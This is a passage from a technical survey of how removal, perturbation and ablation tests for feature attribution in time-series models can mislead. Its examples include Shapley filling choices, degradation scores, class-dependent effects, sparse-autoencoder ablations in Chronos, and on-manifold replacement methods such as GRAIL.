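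Blanking also changes a signal's frequency content. Suppose a pipe stays at exactly 20 degrees and an analyst sets a tenth of the window to zero. Before blanking, all the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values) is at frequency zero. Afterward, a tenth of the remaining energy is at other frequencies. An alarm model that responds to fluctuations could react strongly, which would make the blanked stretch seem important even though it was identical to the rest of the signal.

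Real features can be wrongly credited in the same way. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a model that relies on frequencies. When an analyst removes a spike from the input, certain frequencies weaken and the output changes. The spike then looks important, even though the model may never have used the spike's position in time.

Removing frequencies instead of time segments causes a similar problem. *FLEXtime* (2024) shows that setting individual frequency components to zero creates oscillations around the cut, because a sharp cut-off is hard to build from a limited number of waves. An ordinary signal-processing filter of the same length produced fewer artefacts on a recording of a spoken digit.

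If a model normalises each window separately, blanking some readings also rescales the others, so part of the output change may come from readings the analyst did not touch.

### Should behaviour on impossible inputs count?

The model with $c=5$ returns 12 for (2, 0). Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of its output at (2, 2) should take this into account.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal filling. They distinguish an object's true properties from the numbers entered into the model. The pipe's temperature constrains what working thermometers report, but someone can still enter a different number. To find out how an input affects the output, they argue, one should set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. This is an intervention in the sense used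 in causal inference.

The alternative is conditional filling, which draws the unknown values from those that occur together with the known ones. If one thermometer reads 2, conditional filling gives the other a 2 as well. The expected output is then 2 once either reading is known, and the two thermometers share the credit equally:

| Model | Marginal, first | Marginal, second | Conditional, first | Conditional, second |
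|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $c=5$ | 12 | −10 | 1 | 1 |

When $c=0$, the model doesn't use the second thermometer, yet conditional filling gives it half the credit. This is Janzing and colleagues' main objection to conditional filling, and they work through the same case with two binary features. An engineer who relied on the conditional scores might keep paying to maintain a sensor that has no effect on the output.

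SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, made the dispute harder to follow. Its original theory was based on conditional filling, but the software approximated this with marginal filling. Janzing and colleagues think the calculation was right and the theory wrong.

They also report experiments on linear models, some fitted to smartphone motion data, in which marginal filling came closer to the correct scores. They took the correct score for each feature to be its weight times its distance from its average. Marginal filling computes exactly this for a linear model, so the experiments cannot show which definition of importance is better.

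Frye and colleagues disagree. They argue that a model's outputs are meaningless on kinds of input it wasn't trained on, so models that agree on all real data should receive the same explanation. Because $x_1=x_2$ in real data, adding a multiple of $x_1-x_2$ to a model doesn't change its outputs there, but it can change the marginal scores by any amount.

Someone could exploit this freedom to hide how a model works. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both versions.

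In another experiment, which resembles a sensor problem, they simulated 20 noisy readings of a hidden state that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the examples, the first five readings followed the opposite state. An outlier detector found these examples with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation should give the five deviating readings the highest scores. Marginal filling failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. It combined readings from examples in different states, which created new outliers during the calculation.

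Conditional filling made far fewer mistakes, but Frye and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could draw the missing values from the exact distribution. A plant would have to estimate that distribution.

Conditional scores are also less informative about the individual model. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional scores come closer to describing which features are informative about the outcome. This is useful to someone studying the process, but less useful to an engineer who wants to disconnect the second thermometer. Disconnecting it is safe when $c=0$ but disastrous when $c=5$.

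Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional filling a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Marginal filling makes the explanation depend on behaviour unrelated to what the model learned from its data. Exact conditional filling requires a separate distribution for every subset of features, or more than a million distributions for 20 sensors.

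Conditional scores also change when a redundant feature is added. Suppose a model multiplies the readings of a flow meter and a thermometer, which are independent and both average zero. If they read 2 and 3, the output is 6 and each gets a score of 3. If a second thermometer is added that always gives the same reading as the first, the output is still 6, but each thermometer gets a score of 1 and the flow meter's score rises to 4, so the extra thermometer makes the flow meter seem more important.

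Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, also criticise both approaches, although two of them helped write the 2019 defence of marginal filling. They keep the idea of intervention but evaluate the model only on inputs on the data manifold.

### Reading a removal test as a fault test

Part of the dispute disappears if the removal test is used only to predict how the model will respond when a sensor fails. Suppose the model with $c=5$ is in use on a pipe at 2 degrees, and the second thermometer fails and sends a zero. The model returns 12, an error of 10. Setting the reading to zero in a test beforehand would have produced exactly the same error. A failed sensor is also a real example of the distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between the true property and the number that reaches the model, since the two no longer match.

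The objection about random seeds is weaker here because a plant runs one particular trained model. If that model has a large $c$, it affects the plant even if it arose by chance in training, so a fault test should detect it.

As a measure of reliance in normal operation, however, a score of 10 is far too high. Working thermometers might disagree by a tenth of a degree, which changes this model's output by about half a degree. The effect isn't zero either, so filling the gap with the first thermometer's reading slightly understates the second one's role. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the output's noise is

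$$0.1\times\sqrt{6^2+5^2}\approx0.78$$

compared with 0.1 for the model with $c=0$. The claim that the two models behave identically on real data therefore holds only when the noise is negligible.

For a linear model, an analyst could scale the result of the blanking test down to a realistic disagreement. But a neural network may respond completely differently to a disagreement of two degrees than to one of a tenth of a degree, so the analyst may learn nothing about ordinary use from the blanking test.

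Even as a fault test, blanking is valid only for the fault it imitates. If the second thermometer sticks at 2, the model with $c=5$ makes no error while the pipe stays at 2, but when the pipe warms to 3, the output is 8, an error of 5. If the thermometer instead reads three degrees too high while the pipe is at 2, the output is −13, an error of −15. In addition, the change in output equals the error only if the original output was correct.

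Many removal tests change the input in ways that no likely fault would. Permutation replaces a sensor's reading with one from an unrelated moment, which could result from mixed-up files but not from a worn-out thermometer. Perturbation tests often blank the highest-ranked points wherever they occur, which can leave dozens of small gaps scattered across time and channels. Ordinary sensor failures would rarely produce that pattern, so the resulting score may measure neither how much the model relies on those points in normal use nor how sensitive it is to a realistic fault.

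## What have experiments found when attribution tests are themselves tested?

Perturbation tests check a feature attribution by replacing the points it ranks highest, so spoofing can distort their results too. Several experiments have examined how reliable these tests are by varying the replacement values, comparing results between classes, or using artificial signals in which the researchers had placed the important feature.

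### The degradation score

The fuller version of the test goes through each window twice. One pass replaces the most relevant points first, and the other replaces the least relevant points first. After each step, the analyst records the probability that the model gives to a chosen class, usually the one it originally predicted. With a good ranking, this probability should fall quickly in the first pass and slowly in the second. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves:

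$$DS=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{least}}-q_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps, and $q_i^{\text{least}}$ and $q_i^{\text{most}}$ are the probabilities after step $i$ of each pass. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a bearing is worn, and the test gives these results:

| Points replaced | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
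| 20% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The score is $1.45/3\approx0.48$, and the maximum is 1. A score of zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the points ranked least relevant affected the output more.

Early tests on time series used only the first pass and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) showed that this can be misleading because some replacements worsen the model's predictions wherever they are made. If the probability in the example fell to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 in both passes, the first pass alone would make the ranking look excellent, but the degradation score would be zero. The paper proposed a related measure, the Perturbation Effect Size, which also compares the two passes but gives more weight to the early steps.

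Subtracting one curve from the other removes only the damage that both passes share. Replacing a reading of 3 with zero is a much larger edit than replacing a reading of 0.1, so a ranking that simply puts the most extreme readings first could score well because its first pass makes the larger edits.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) still uses a version of the test, on 30 sales series, as its strongest evidence that its attributions reflect the model's behaviour. The attributions beat a random ranking, which is a useful control, but a ranking by the size of the edit might also beat a random one.

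### Sixteen replacements, one suspicious number

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared 16 replacement rules and seven attribution methods. Nine rules replaced single points with values such as zero, the dataset's maximum or a value outside the range of the data. The other seven replaced stretches a tenth as long as the series. They replaced more and more of the top-ranked points, up to about three-quarters of the series, and counted how many series changed their predicted class. They did not repeat the test starting with the least relevant points.

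Which attribution method changed the most predictions depended on how the chosen points were replaced. On FordA, a two-class set of sensor recordings, replacing single points with zero changed the prediction for 2,029 of 3,601 series when occlusion chose the points, and for 1,743 to 1,746 with the other six methods. When Schlegel and Keim replaced stretches with an abnormally low value, the count fell to 1,639 for occlusion and rose to 2,088 for saliency, which uses the model's gradients. They compare this second replacement to an adversarial attack and doubt that it reveals how the model makes decisions on real data.

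Every method except occlusion changed the predicted class of between 1,743 and 1,746 series under all nine single-point rules, whether the inserted value was zero, the maximum or the minimum. That is 48.4% of the series, close to the 48.7% that belong to the smaller class. The network probably assigned nearly every heavily altered series to the same class, so only series from the other class could change. If so, the counts provide almost no evidence for ranking the methods.

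The pattern is the same on FordB, a similar dataset, where most single-point counts are 1,777 of 3,636 series. Schlegel and Keim suspected that this network had learned a narrow range of values for one class and put everything else in the other, much like an outlier detector. With KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, replacing stretches with zeros flipped 3,472 series, but usually only after many points had changed.

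### When only one class responds

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) investigated why the predicted label of so many series doesn't change in these tests. They cite Schlegel and Keim's finding that at most 60% of samples changed label on most datasets. The published counts support this only for FordA, where the best combination reached 58%. The best combinations reached 95% on FordB and 99.8% on ElectricDevices, which has seven classes.

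Baer and colleagues used those three datasets and Wafer, a two-class set of recordings. They trained two kinds of neural network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and applied five attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and occlusion. They tested six ways of replacing a reading: with zero, a local average, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, the original reading with its sign flipped, or the original reading subtracted from the series maximum. For each network and dataset, they took 300 test series per class and replaced up to half of each series in steps of 2%.

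Inserting zeros or local averages often gave the highest degradation scores, and occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP tended to do best. But the scores differed widely between classes, which the average scores don't show. The table gives the scores for occlusion when the test inserted zeros. The class scores were calculated from the published averages and class differences.

| Dataset and network | Average | Lower-scoring class | Higher-scoring class |
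|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, ResNet | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer, ResNet | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.263 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In all six cases, nearly the whole average came from one class. For the other, the order of replacement made almost no difference.

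The test can't separate good rankings from bad ones in a class that doesn't respond. On FordB with InceptionTime and local averages, occlusion scored 0.190 in class 1 and plain gradients scored −0.158. In class 0 their scores were 0.014 and 0.016. An analyst who saw only the class 0 results would consider the two methods equally good.

Changing the replacement could reverse the conclusion about the same rankings. For occlusion on Wafer with ResNet, the average score was 0.329 with local averages, which suggests that the rankings are good, and −0.164 with Gaussian noise, which suggests that they are backwards. The network and the series were also unchanged. *GRAIL* (2026) presents a more recent explanation method for time series and scores every method in its evaluation under both an off-manifold and an on-manifold replacement.

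### Does the inserted value count as evidence?

Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier can learn to associate the inserted value with one of the classes. Suppose healthy bearings give a nearly flat signal and worn ones vibrate. Setting points to zero makes a worn bearing look healthier, so the probability of "worn" falls, and it falls faster if the vibrating stretches are zeroed first. A healthy bearing still looks healthy after the same edit, so its two curves both stay high and its score is near zero however good the ranking is.

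To explore this, they inserted constants from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. The series had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so even the extreme constants were fairly ordinary values. For occlusion on Wafer with InceptionTime, the lower-scoring class scored −0.337 when the constant was −1 and 0.056 when it was 1, though it may not be the same class in both cases. The best constant varied between datasets, networks and attribution methods, though 0.5 often did well on FordA and FordB.

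These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. A model may also recognise a healthy bearing by the absence of vibration anywhere in the window. Removing any small group of points then shouldn't lower the probability of "healthy", and a score near zero would describe the model correctly. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from a failure of the test.

Baer and colleagues propose a penalty that makes the imbalance visible:

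$$DS_c=\overline{DS}-\alpha\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\tfrac12\left|\overline{DS}_1-\overline{DS}_0\right|$$

where $\overline{DS}$ is the average score over all series, $\overline{DS}_0$ and $\overline{DS}_1$ are the class averages, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty between 0 and 1. If worn bearings score 0.48 and healthy ones score 0, the average is 0.24, the penalty with $\alpha=1$ is also 0.24, and the adjusted score is zero. With two equally large classes and $\alpha=1$, the adjusted score is always the score of the worse class, because

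$$\frac{a+b}{2}-\frac{|a-b|}{2}=\min(a,b)$$

With more than two classes, $\Delta$ is half the average difference over all pairs of classes. On ElectricDevices, $\Delta$ lowered the score for occlusion with zeros, used with InceptionTime, from 0.269 to 0.162. Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over so many pairs may understate the problem in a single class.

The penalty shows a difference between classes but not its cause. The attributions may be worse for one class, or the test may not work for that class. Telling which is true requires data in which the important points are known.

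### Signals with a known feature

In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues created synthetic data. Each series had 150 points of random noise, with one feature added at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes contained the same kind of feature, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long. Combining the four kinds of feature with the two class differences gave eight datasets.

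Baer and colleagues compared the degradation score with a direct measure of how well each attribution found the feature. Precision is the share of highly ranked points that lie inside the feature, and recall is the share of the feature's points that rank highly. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises both, and they rescaled it so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. If the feature covers 20% of a series and the area is 0.6, the rescaled value is $(0.6-0.2)/(1-0.2)=0.5$.

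Averaged over networks and attribution methods, class 1 scored better on the direct measure in seven of the eight datasets, while class 0 scored better on the degradation score in six. Within each dataset and class, the average rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so series in which the attribution found the feature well did not reliably get high degradation scores.

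Averaging over both networks hides a further disagreement. The table gives results with zeros as the replacement, for two datasets in which the feature was twice as strong in class 1.

| Feature, attribution method and network | Found the feature, class 0 / class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 / class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sine wave, occlusion, ResNet | 0.308 / 0.681 | 0.561 / 0.231 |
| Sine wave, occlusion, InceptionTime | 0.219 / 0.681 | 0.417 / 0.428 |
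| Trend, integrated gradients, ResNet | 0.074 / 0.278 | 0.446 / 0.051 |
| Trend, integrated gradients, InceptionTime | 0.451 / 0.588 | −0.011 / 0.718 |

In all four rows, the attribution located the feature better in class 1. With ResNet, the degradation score was better for class 0. With InceptionTime, the score was about equal for the two classes on the sine wave and much better for class 1 on the trend.

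Baer and colleagues do not explain the reversal. InceptionTime's result for the trend would be expected if erasing a strong feature made a series look like the weaker class, which would lower the probability of class 1 and leave class 0 mostly unaffected. ResNet's result is the opposite. Another possibility is that the two networks favor different classes when a series has no feature. Every training series contained one, so the data didn't determine how to classify a series whose feature had been erased. Recording each network's prediction for pure noise would be a simple way to check, but the study doesn't report these predictions.

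Strange replacement values are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Baer and colleagues repeated the test with random noise similar to the background, ResNet still scored higher in class 0 on the sine-wave data (0.334 against 0.229 with occlusion). The noise made each inserted point plausible, but a series without any feature was still unlike the training data.

The direct measure also has a weakness, because it gives low scores to attributions that cover only part of the feature. A network might recognise a level shift from its edges alone, and an attribution that correctly marked only the edges would score badly. The disagreement between the measures shows that a high degradation score is poor evidence that an attribution has found the feature that separates the classes, but given this weakness, it doesn't prove that the degradation score is the faulty measure.

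### Switching off features inside Chronos

Researchers also run removal tests on a model's internal components. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) ran them on Chronos-T5-Large, a time-series foundation model with 710 million parameters, after training a sparse autoencoder on it. This auxiliary network converts a layer's 1,024 numbers into 8,192 features, keeps the 64 largest, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from those 64. Switching off (or "ablating") a feature means setting its value to zero, rebuilding the layer's output without it, and running the rest of the model on the result.

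Mishra measured the damage with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. All 392 single-feature ablations across three encoder layers made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that the model uses each of these features and that, when one is removed, the others cannot supply its information.

That conclusion is too strong, because rebuilding a layer's output changes it even when no feature is missing. The measured damage for feature $j$ has two parts:

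$$\Delta_j=\big[\text{CRPS}_{\text{rebuilt without }j}-\text{CRPS}_{\text{rebuilt}}\big]+\big[\text{CRPS}_{\text{rebuilt}}-\text{CRPS}_{\text{original}}\big]$$

The second part is the same for every feature in a layer. If it is large enough, every ablation will appear harmful, even removing a feature that does nothing. Mishra does not report a run with rebuilding alone or any test with random directions.

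The results from the last encoder layer suggest that this matters. In the largest run, ablating 200 features one at a time raised the CRPS by an average of 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Yet when Mishra removed all 200 cumulatively, the CRPS only went from 3.59 to 3.58. It is hard to see how each feature could be essential if removing them all together doesn't raise the CRPS. Both results would make sense if rebuilding added a fixed amount of about 2.4 to the CRPS, provided that the cumulative curve already included it at its starting point. Mishra instead suggests that the layer contains features that don't suit the test data, so removing them adapts the model to it.

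The effects of single ablations varied much more in the middle encoder layer. The median ablation raised the CRPS by 1.26 and the worst raised it by 38.61, a spread that a constant effect can't explain. But removing 64 features cumulatively brought the CRPS to only 25.32, which is less than the increase from the worst single ablation. If that feature was among the 64, the forecasts were better when others were removed with it than when it was removed alone. This could happen if removing one feature leaves an inconsistent signal, in which case the ablation would be spoofing and not just deleting. Random variation may also play a part, since this run used only four sampled forecasts per window.

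*AdaCast* (2026) included the missing control in a similar experiment on a related model, Chronos-Bolt. It trained sparse autoencoders on the model's 12 decoder blocks and measured the effect of rebuilding alone. In the last two blocks, all 64 ablations made the forecasts worse on each of four datasets, and the median effect was 6.7 to 70.8 times that of rebuilding. Rebuilding error therefore can't explain those results, but it may still explain many of Mishra's, which come from a different model's encoder layers.

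Neither study tested whether moving a layer's output the same distance as an ablation, but in a random direction, would worsen forecasts as much. If it did, the ablation would show that the layer is fragile, not that the feature is important. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) suggests this could happen. It scaled the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders to various lengths and compared their effects with those of random changes. For ordinary autoencoders, the language model responded about as strongly to the errors as to the random changes.

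A related control, which *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) calls common practice, compares chosen components with random ones. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied it to attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. In a word-copying task, zeroing the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.41 per head on new examples, compared with 0.03 for random heads. The five heads clearly mattered more than others, but Huang points out that a head's output is never exactly zero in training, so part of the effect may still be a reaction to an unfamiliar input.

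The Chronos ablations therefore do not distinguish a feature's importance from the damage caused by ablating it. The wide spread of effects in the middle layer is some evidence that its features differ in importance, but the fact that every ablation was harmful is not. *AdaCast* also shows that the distinction matters in practice. On all four datasets, adapting only the last three decoder blocks, where ablation did the most harm, improved forecasts less than adapting the best group of blocks.

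## How can feature importance be tested without being misled by unnatural inputs?

Researchers have tried to keep replacement values from distorting removal tests by retraining the model, training it on altered windows before deployment, or generating replacements that fit the rest of the signal. Each method measures a slightly different kind of importance.

### Removing and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced the first of these remedies in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An analyst replaces the top-ranked readings of every window in both the training and test data, then trains a new model on the altered data. A large fall in accuracy suggests that a classifier needs those readings.

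Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) explain in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* that retraining reduces the part of the drop in performance that comes from unfamiliar inputs, because the new model has seen the same replacement throughout training. They object that ROAR then evaluates the new model instead of the one that made the original predictions.

Suppose the model in use for the two thermometers is $6x_1-5x_2$, and an analyst sets the second reading to zero in all the data. A new model trained on this data learns to copy the first thermometer and makes no errors. The same happens with the roles reversed, so ROAR would rate each thermometer as unimportant on its own. Yet in the model in use, a one-degree error in the second thermometer changes the output by five degrees.

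A retrained model can also learn to predict the class from which part of the input was removed. For example, if an attribution method marks the start of the window for healthy bearings and the end for worn ones, the new model can classify a bearing by the position of the gap. Accuracy would stay high even if the method had correctly marked all the useful vibration.

ROAR suits engineers who are choosing sensors for their next model, because they need to know how well a new model could perform without each one. But it takes a lot of compute, since comparing seven attribution methods at five removal levels with three random seeds requires 105 training runs.

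### Training on altered windows before deployment

In 2023, Hugues Turbé and colleagues proposed adding altered windows to the training data of the model to be explained. The replacement values used in the test then resemble data the model was trained on, and the test still applies to the original model.

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, describe the test that goes with this training. It considers only readings with positive scores, and replaces a growing share of them with random values, usually from a normal distribution. At each step it records the relative fall in the probability of the predicted class:

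$$\tilde S=\frac{S(X)-S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

where $X$ is the original window and $\bar X$ the altered one. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives 0.67. One summary measure covers the removal of the most relevant readings, and a second also takes the least relevant ones into account.

This training changes what the model does with an incomplete window. If a forecaster minimises squared error and can recognise which readings are missing, its best output is the average right answer given the readings that remain:

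$$f^*(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$$

where $S$ is the set of remaining readings. For the thermometers, the best output for "2, missing" is 2. The model therefore behaves much as it would under conditional filling, without a separate generator. Random noise within the normal range is harder to recognise as missing data, so the formula applies less well to it.

The main objection to noise training is that engineers have to do it before they deploy the model, and it makes some models less accurate. Papadeas and colleagues tested SHAP explanations of four classifiers on five datasets, using four rules for the replacement values. They left out noise training because it reduced the accuracy of classifiers other than deep neural networks in their preliminary tests.

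The choice of rule made little difference for most combinations of dataset and classifier, with some clear exceptions. Papadeas and colleagues also varied how SHAP itself fills missing segments, using either zeros or the average training series. For a ResNet network on recordings of star brightness, zeros looked better when the test inserted the overall mean, but the average series looked better when the test inserted local means. For another classifier on recordings of hand movements, accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as the test replaced more readings.

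Papadeas and colleagues conclude that noise training is important for consistent rankings. Their results fit this conclusion but don't establish it, because they did not repeat the comparison with noise training. ResNet would have been a good candidate for this because it is a deep network.

Noise training may be worth using where it does not reduce accuracy, since randomised training and random masking can also make a model more robust. However, a model trained on randomly scattered noise may still receive inputs unlike its training data when a test replaces an entire heartbeat or every peak in a window.

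### A forecaster with a built-in absent state

Another way to make removal familiar is to build it into the model. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, do this with a forecaster called IB-Forecast. It first normalises each channel of the window and subtracts its usual daily or weekly pattern:

$$D=\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}-Q$$

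Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the window's mean and standard deviation, and $Q$ is a seasonal profile that the model learns. The remainder $D$ contains whatever is unusual about this window. The model divides $D$ into short patches, opens or closes a gate for each one, and forecasts using only the patches with open gates. It then adds back the seasonal pattern and the level.

Closing a gate sets that patch of $D$ to zero, which corresponds to readings of $\mu+\sigma Q$. If a pipe's window has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the profile is 1.5 at three in the afternoon, closing the gate sets the temperature at that hour to 23 degrees. The patch then looks like an ordinary afternoon instead of a failed sensor, and the model was trained on many closed patches.

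Zheng and colleagues deleted the selected patches and measured how much the forecast changed, then kept only those patches and measured the change again. They divided both changes by the change from deleting everything and subtracted the second result from the first, so a perfect selection scores 1.

The model's own selections scored 0.95 and 0.92 on two electricity transformer datasets and 0.85 on weather data, while using 14% to 20% of the patches. Occlusion, applied to the same model with the same number of patches, scored 0.82, 0.64 and 0.70. Random selections scored below −0.5. The sparse models had at most 3.5% higher squared error than models that used the full input.

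The test favours IB-Forecast because it deletes patches the same way the model does when it closes their gates. The measure also means little without a limit on the number of patches kept. When Zheng and colleagues removed that limit from training, the model opened every gate and scored a perfect 1 without showing which patches mattered.

A closed patch can also affect the forecast indirectly. Its readings contribute to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the network that sets the gates takes all patches as input, including closed ones. Closed patches are guaranteed to have no direct effect once the gates, mean and standard deviation are fixed. Most models don't have even this guarantee, but it doesn't help with a model that a plant already runs.

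### Filling the gap with plausible values

For an existing model, the usual remedy is on-manifold replacement. A generator estimates the distribution of the removed values given the remaining ones, and the analyst averages the model's output over many draws from that distribution.

A Gaussian process is one of the simplest generators. It treats the readings as jointly normal, usually with a correlation that weakens as they get further apart in time. Suppose a temperature averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation is 0.9 between consecutive readings, 0.81 two steps apart, and so on. If a reading is missing between 23 and 24, its expected value is

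$$20+\frac{0.9}{1+0.9^2}\,(3+4)\approx23.5$$

with a standard deviation of about 0.65. The generator will therefore mostly insert values between 22 and 25, whereas a blanking test would insert 0 or 20.

A diffusion model can learn much more complicated patterns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, use one to test attributions for images. They replace the removed pixels with random noise and then repeatedly move the image towards more probable ones:

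$$x\leftarrow x+c\,\nabla_x\log P(x)+\sqrt{2c}\,\varepsilon$$

where $c$ sets the step size, $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise and the gradient, called the score, points towards higher probability. The remaining pixels stay fixed.

Suppose the first thermometer's reading stays at 2 and the second's is normally within about 0.1 degrees of it. If the second reading starts at 0, the gradient is $(2-0)/0.1^2=200$. With $c=0.001$, the first step moves that reading to 0.2, apart from the noise. Each later step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after a few dozen steps the pair is back near (2, 2).

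Zhu and colleagues checked their generated images with an out-of-distribution detector. For a ResNet-50 classifier, the detector's AUROC was 0.90 on images from the usual insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 on theirs. The generated images were therefore closer to the training distribution, but still detectable as out-of-distribution. Generating each image takes a few seconds on a modern graphics processor, and a test needs a new image for every removal step.

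The most serious objection to plausible fills is that they can restore the evidence the analyst meant to remove. If a worn bearing vibrates on both sides of a gap, a good generator will fill the gap with more vibration. The alarm model's output then stays the same, even if the model relied heavily on that stretch. As with any conditional filling, the result measures how much information the stretch adds to the rest of the window, not which readings the model used.

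Zhu and colleagues try to avoid this by also pushing each generated image away from the predicted class, using the gradients of the model under test, much as an adversarial attack does. As the gap grows, there are more pixels to push, so the model's confidence could fall steadily even if the attribution were poor. Zhu and colleagues report that confidence falls more smoothly in their test than in deletion tests, but smoothness is weak evidence that a test is accurate, because the push could produce it. They tested only images, so the detector results may not carry over to sensor data.

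### GRAIL under two removal operators

*GRAIL* replaces whole regions of a time series, instead of single readings, with generated data. In an electrocardiogram, the regions are the named waves of a heartbeat, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike from the ventricles. The method describes each region by features such as its level, trend and largest peak. It then draws new values for these features from a reference set, by default examples labelled normal. A Gaussian process generates a curve that matches those values and joins the readings on either side.

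The regions are the players in a Shapley-style game. Owen values, a two-level version of Shapley values, divide the model's output among the regions and then divide each region's share among its features. Fixed facts about a patient, such as age, can be players too. The method is slow, taking about 18 seconds to process one heartbeat.

The evaluation removes one region at a time and computes the rank correlation between the size of the model's response and the importance the method assigned to that region. It uses two removal operators, one that regenerates the region with the Gaussian process and one that splices in a replacement that need not fit the signal. The table compares the method with integrated gradients on six datasets.

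| Dataset | Examples | *GRAIL*, generated | *GRAIL*, spliced | Integrated gradients, generated | Integrated gradients, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 0.872 | −0.184 | −0.288 | 0.568 |
| Synthetic with fixed facts | 30 | 0.921 | 0.219 | 0.526 | 0.358 |
| Heartbeats | 100 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 20 | 0.657 | 0.535 | 0.317 | 0.406 |
| FordA | 24 | 0.864 | 0.048 | 0.077 | 0.311 |
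| Wafer | 24 | 0.542 | −0.079 | 0.007 | 0.081 |

On the first dataset, each method looks good under one operator and worse than random under the other. Such a reversal can occur even when the model does not react strangely, so it is not enough to conclude that the spliced result is an artefact and the generated one is correct.

Suppose a model adds the average levels of two segments, which are 30 and 10. Replacing each segment with zero changes the output by 30 and 10, so the first segment ranks higher. Replacing them with their normal levels, 29 and 5, changes the output by 1 and 5, so the second ranks higher. An attribution method that uses one of these replacements will get a correlation of 1 in a test that uses the same replacement and −1 in a test that uses the other. Both rankings are right, but replacing with zero measures the contribution of a segment's whole level, while replacing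 with the normal level measures the contribution of its departure from normal.

GRAIL has an advantage in the generated test because the same generator supplies both its scores and the test. Its high correlations therefore mainly show that it predicts the effects of its own kind of removal. Under the spliced test, it is not the best method on any of the six datasets. *GRAIL* claims that the method also outperforms its competitors on real data under their own operator, but on the heartbeat data it scores 0.374 on the spliced test, well below the 0.517 of WindowSHAP, which divides the series into windows and computes Shapley values for them.

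The samples are also small. GRAIL's advantage over the other methods under generated removal is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. Additional runs on the synthetic data, with 40 to 80 results each, gave it about 0.62 to 0.66 instead of 0.872.

One way to check whether the generated regions are plausible is to test the generator's calibration. If its uncertainty is accurate, real readings should fall below its predicted 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for this comparison was 0.23 to 0.40, so the generator is badly miscalibrated.

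The Gaussian process fitted the synthetic data worst, because it generates smooth curves and the background in that data is independent noise. A smooth patch in a noisy signal is itself unusual, so it is doubtful that the test behind the 0.872 was "on-manifold". Replacing the Gaussian process with a neural generator lowered the generated score from 0.66 to 0.61 and raised the spliced score from −0.09 to 0.34, so the contrast between the two tests depends partly on the generator.

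With industrial sensors, the generator can also produce unnatural inputs because it uses only data from the channel it is filling and draws a missing region's features independently of the other regions. For example, it could give the second thermometer a smooth, realistic stretch at 25 degrees while the first reads 20. Each channel would look natural, but the pair would be off-manifold.

### Changing the path of integrated gradients

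Jang and colleagues changed the path that integrated gradients takes from the baseline to the real window. Instead of scaling the whole window up from zero, their method, TIMING, chooses random segments, scales only those, and leaves the other readings at their real values:

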